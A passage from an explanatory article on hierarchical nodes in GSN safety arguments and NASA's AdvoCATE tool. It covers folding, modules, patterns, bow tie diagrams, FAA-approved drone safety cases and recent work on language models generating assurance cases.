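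The definitions do not depend on the wording of the nodes. If someone replaced the text of every node in the example with nonsense, h would still be a hierarchical strategy and the skeleton would still be the original tree. The argument would still be fully developed even if E1 referred to a test that the system failed. The theory also does not check whether G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1.

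When a box is closed, Theorem 5 likewise ensures that the resulting diagram, such as G1→h→G4→E2, is well formed, but not that the shortened argument is convincing. The theory requires context, assumption and justification nodes to stay with the nodes they qualify, but otherwise gives them little role.

AdvoCATE can go slightly further by checking metadata that engineers attach to nodes, such as the severity of a hazard. Denney and Pai call this lightweight semantic checking and contrast it with encoding the argument in a language that a machine can check. The developers of another tool, the D-Case editor, made such encoding possible by connecting it to Agda, a proof assistant that can check a formalised argument for consistency. Engineers would still have to decide whether the argument's formal premises are true of the aircraft.

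## How was the work taken up?

Hierarchy became a working part of AdvoCATE, though hinodes remained largely separate from the tool's other features. There is little sign that anyone outside the NASA group adopted hierarchy. Recent papers on writing safety arguments with language models cite the group for other work, such as its definition of argument patterns.

### Making hinodes in AdvoCATE

Denney and Whiteside built the first version in 2012, when the definition that most closely matched the software did not yet cover hierarchical goals. By the time of Denney and Pai's later journal article, AdvoCATE supported all three kinds of hinode, and the user often needed to select only one node.

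To make HG2, the procedural half of the traffic-avoidance argument, the user selects its top goal, G8, and chooses a "hierarchize" command. The user has not marked a lower limit, so the box extends to the bottom of the argument. To make HS1, which has to stop partway down, the user selects G8 again, together with G11 and G15, the two goals that should stay visible below.

G8 is therefore inside the box in one case and outside it in the other. This is because HS1 has to start with a strategy, but it could easily confuse a new user. The user can also select a strategy and enclose everything beneath it, which is how Denney and Pai made HS3. AdvoCATE did not allow empty hinodes, so an author could not sketch an outline in closed boxes and fill them in later. Denney and Pai planned to change this.

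Their article also describes in words what each kind of hinode may enclose, but the description of hierarchical goals does not fit their own example. They say that a hierarchical goal encloses a "well-developed" fragment, one whose root is a goal and whose leaves are goals or evidence. But one branch of HG1, the technical half of the traffic-avoidance argument, ends at the unfinished strategy about airworthiness. The 2015 rules allow HG1, so the article's wording is probably too narrow.

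AdvoCATE's rules for drawing arguments are less strict than the theory's. Each time an engineer saves a diagram, the tool checks its structure and reports problems as errors or warnings. By default, a loop is an error, but a node with two parents or a goal connected directly to another goal produces only a warning. Users can change these settings or turn a check off.

This suits ordinary editing but causes a problem for folding. Suppose two goals share a piece of evidence, and an engineer wants to put one goal and the evidence in a box. The arrow from the other goal would then end at a node inside the box, which the theory forbids. Denney and Pai do not explain what the hierarchize command does in this situation.

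### Modules, patterns and queries

Denney and Pai also developed a formal theory of modules. Their journal article defines a containment relation under which a module can hold arguments or other modules. For example, the module for flight phases holds six arguments, which cover taxi, take-off, and the stages of flying out and back through the corridor. The "is inside" relation for hinodes, by contrast, applies to the nodes of a single argument.

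The two relations also differ in what happens when an author reorganises the material. Putting nodes in a hinode leaves the skeleton unchanged, but moving a module can invalidate a reference. This is because the theory of modules restricts references according to where modules sit in the hierarchy.

Denney and Pai had not combined their theories of hierarchy and modules. The theory of hierarchy covered only core GSN, and the theory of modules did not include hinodes. They removed the modular elements from the traffic-avoidance argument before folding it.

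This may explain why the version used for folding assumes that the radar reliably detects intruders. In the modular version, the avoidance argument cites a claim from the detection module as context. The version used for folding has no such citation. If the assumption replaced the citation, the real safety case supported a claim that the folded example only assumes. The example would still show how a closed box can hide an assumption, but it would make the real argument look weaker than it was.

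Denney and Pai had also not yet combined patterns with hierarchy. A pattern is a template for an argument, with placeholders for the details of a particular system. One of the Swift's patterns starts with the claim that a hazard is mitigated, and AdvoCATE fills in the name of each hazard from a table. A pattern can also specify how often a step may repeat, or allow a choice between steps.

Patterns offer another way to understand a large generated argument. Denney and Pai expect a pattern to be easier to understand and evaluate than the argument made from it, because the pattern is usually much smaller. A reviewer could read the pattern to learn the plan of the argument, without folding anything, but would still have to check the data in the table, since a sound pattern can produce a poor argument if the table omits a hazard.

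Combining patterns with hierarchy could save work. The Swift's argument, for example, repeats the same few nodes for every verification condition. If an engineer could draw a box around those nodes once, in the pattern, AdvoCATE could put the box in every copy. Denney and Pai list this kind of extension as future work, along with using metadata to find possible boxes automatically. Denney and Whiteside had argued in 2012 that a tool should use the regular structure of generated arguments, so an important part of their proposal remained unfinished.

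Queries also worked only on core GSN, because Denney and Pai had not yet worked out how they should treat hinodes. A query selects the parts of an argument that meet some condition, so an assessor could ask for every claim about a regulation and everything below it.

AdvoCATE also has a simpler Show/Hide command, which can hide a node, its children or the paths leading to and from it. Denney and Pai use it in their article to show a single step of AutoCert's aileron proof, the same proof that Denney and Whiteside had used to demonstrate hinodes. Show/Hide is probably quicker for preparing a figure, but it does not create a labelled node to stand for the hidden material. Denney and Pai's choice suggests that even the developers did not always need hinodes to make a large argument readable.

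### Safety cases that regulators approved

The group used AdvoCATE for real unmanned aircraft missions. Denney and Pai's 2017 slides, *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*, describe two safety cases that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved.

One was for MIZOPEX, a 2013 mission off the coast of Alaska that used air defence radar to look for other traffic. This was probably the source of the traffic-avoidance example, which also involves radar and a corridor leading to international airspace. The other was for a fleet of small drones that flew beyond their pilots' sight over sparsely populated land.

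The slides list "Hierarchical and Modular refactoring" among AdvoCATE's functions but do not connect hinodes with either approval. The journal article says that the group organised the traffic-avoidance argument into modules and then applied hierarchy to it, which leaves open whether the FAA saw a folded version. The approvals are evidence that the group could produce acceptable safety cases, but they are not evidence that folding helped the regulator.

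*Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, describes how the group used bow tie diagrams when presenting the drone fleet's safety case, to give the FAA an overall picture of the risks. Whiteside was working at Ames again by then, so the collaboration had continued, though on a different kind of diagram.

A bow tie diagram has a dangerous event in the middle, such as an aircraft coming too close to a drone. Possible causes are on the left and possible consequences, such as a mid-air collision, are on the right. Between them are barriers that prevent the event or limit the harm. Radar surveillance is a barrier on the left, and an independent means of ending the flight can be on either side.

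According to Denney and colleagues, the regulators wanted to know how the barriers worked together and how much they reduced the risk, and sometimes also wanted details of a particular barrier, such as the radar. Hicases were meant to meet a similar need by giving readers an overview they could expand where necessary. But here bow tie diagrams provided the overview, and the structured argument had the narrower purpose of showing that the surveillance and avoidance functions worked.

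Unlike a folded GSN argument, a bow tie diagram also includes an estimate of how likely each barrier is to fail dangerously. AdvoCATE uses these estimates to calculate the remaining risk. A hicase can summarise the reasons for believing that the radar works, but the theory of hierarchy provides no way to calculate how much a radar failure would matter.

In their bow tie work, Denney and colleagues found that separate diagrams could become inconsistent because they often contained the same events and barriers, so they defined a single underlying model, called a safety architecture, and treated each diagram as a view of it. This resembles a hicase, which has one skeleton and many possible views. However, a safety architecture is made of events, barriers and controls rather than goals and strategies, and the similarity does not show that one idea came from the other.

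### Other tools and the GSN standard

Denney and Pai reviewed other assurance case tools in their journal article and concluded that, as far as they knew, none had AdvoCATE's automation features. Several could still reduce what a reader sees:

- The Safety Case Toolkit can display a selected node and a chosen number of levels below it.
- Astah GSN can turn a branch of an argument into a module with one click.
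- ASCE, a commercial tool that Denney and Pai thought was possibly among the most widely used, lets users select parts of an argument and edit them as a separate view. It keeps the view consistent with the full diagram.

Neither the Safety Case Toolkit's display nor Astah's command hides the middle of an argument while leaving the goals below it in place, as a hierarchical strategy does. ASCE's views seem more flexible, since users choose what to include. But Denney and Pai do not describe any of these tools as replacing hidden material with a new node that acts as a goal, strategy or evidence. Their review is not conclusive, because the descriptions are brief and they were comparing the tools with their own. It also does not cover features added since.

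The GSN standard did not include hinodes when Denney and Pai wrote the article. They describe modules as part of GSN but hierarchy as their own extension. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) cite a 2023 edition of the standard and list the same six types of node and two types of arrow, along with symbols for patterns. They do not mention hinodes, but they also leave out modules, so their list is incomplete.

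### Graydon's criticism

Graydon, whose 2015 survey included the short paper on hicases, questioned whether formal safety arguments were worth the effort. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets a formal specification, but this does not mean that formalising a safety argument improves it. Graydon warned that formalisation might even reduce an argument's benefit by limiting its audience to people who can read formal logic.

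Denney and Pai reply briefly in their journal article. Their approach formalises the structure of an argument and lets authors write the nodes in ordinary language. They distinguish this from approaches that express the claims in a formal logic, and say in a footnote citing Graydon that the distinction "has sometimes been misunderstood in the literature".

This is a good answer to the worry about readers, at least for hinodes. The claim in G8 is in ordinary English whether or not it is inside a box, and a reader can open or close the box without knowing the definitions behind it. But AdvoCATE also has a command for formalising claims. In the Swift's argument, this command turns the claim that the aileron controller is correctly implemented into an expression in AutoCert's language. Graydon's concern applies to that part of the argument, which few managers or regulators could check for themselves.

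The footnote does not address Graydon's complaint about the lack of evidence. It is also a little unfair as a response to Graydon's comments on hicases, because Graydon had recognised how little the 2013 paper claimed for its formal syntax.

### Arguments written by language models

By 2024, researchers were using language models to write safety arguments. They drew on the NASA group's work, but not noticeably on its work on hierarchy. Odu and colleagues, for example, cite the formal definition of a pattern that Denney and Pai published in 2013 in *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*.

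Odu and colleagues then developed their own way to describe patterns as logical rules, and gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo these rules and information about a system. The models could produce arguments that followed the patterns, but they sometimes had trouble with the relationships between elements and did worse than human experts. Both are now far behind the best models, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

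*SmartGSN*, by Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues (2024), describes an online tool that some of the same researchers built. The paper names AdvoCATE among several existing tools for managing assurance cases. The SmartGSN tool can generate an argument from a pattern, detect patterns in an existing argument, convert structured prose into a diagram and let users edit the result. Its core features do not include folding.

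Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) use "hierarchical" in a different sense, to describe how parent and child nodes connect in the argument tree rather than boxes that contain other nodes. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, they report that arguments from a language model have different "hierarchical linking patterns" from those written by people. The work by Denney and Pai that they cite is a 2015 paper with Ibrahim Habli on safety cases that change while a system is in operation.

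One reason these researchers have not needed hinodes may be that their arguments are small. The generated arguments in Ikhwantri and Marijan's two datasets average only about 16 and 17 nodes. The traffic-avoidance argument is nearly three times that size, and the Swift's is far larger.

Folding could become useful if language models start to produce much larger arguments, but that would depend on the models getting the connections right. When Ikhwantri and Marijan compared the arrows in generated arguments with those in human versions, the average agreement was about 0.18 for one dataset and 0.50 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are rough because the original datasets had no arrows for the generated arguments, so they had GPT-4o add them in a separate step, and because they had to match nodes whose wording was often very different.

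AdvoCATE uses the arrows in the diagram to determine a hinode's contents and type. If a language model connected a piece of evidence to the wrong goal, the diagram could still satisfy every structural rule, and AdvoCATE could fold it as usual, hiding the mistake inside the closed hinode.
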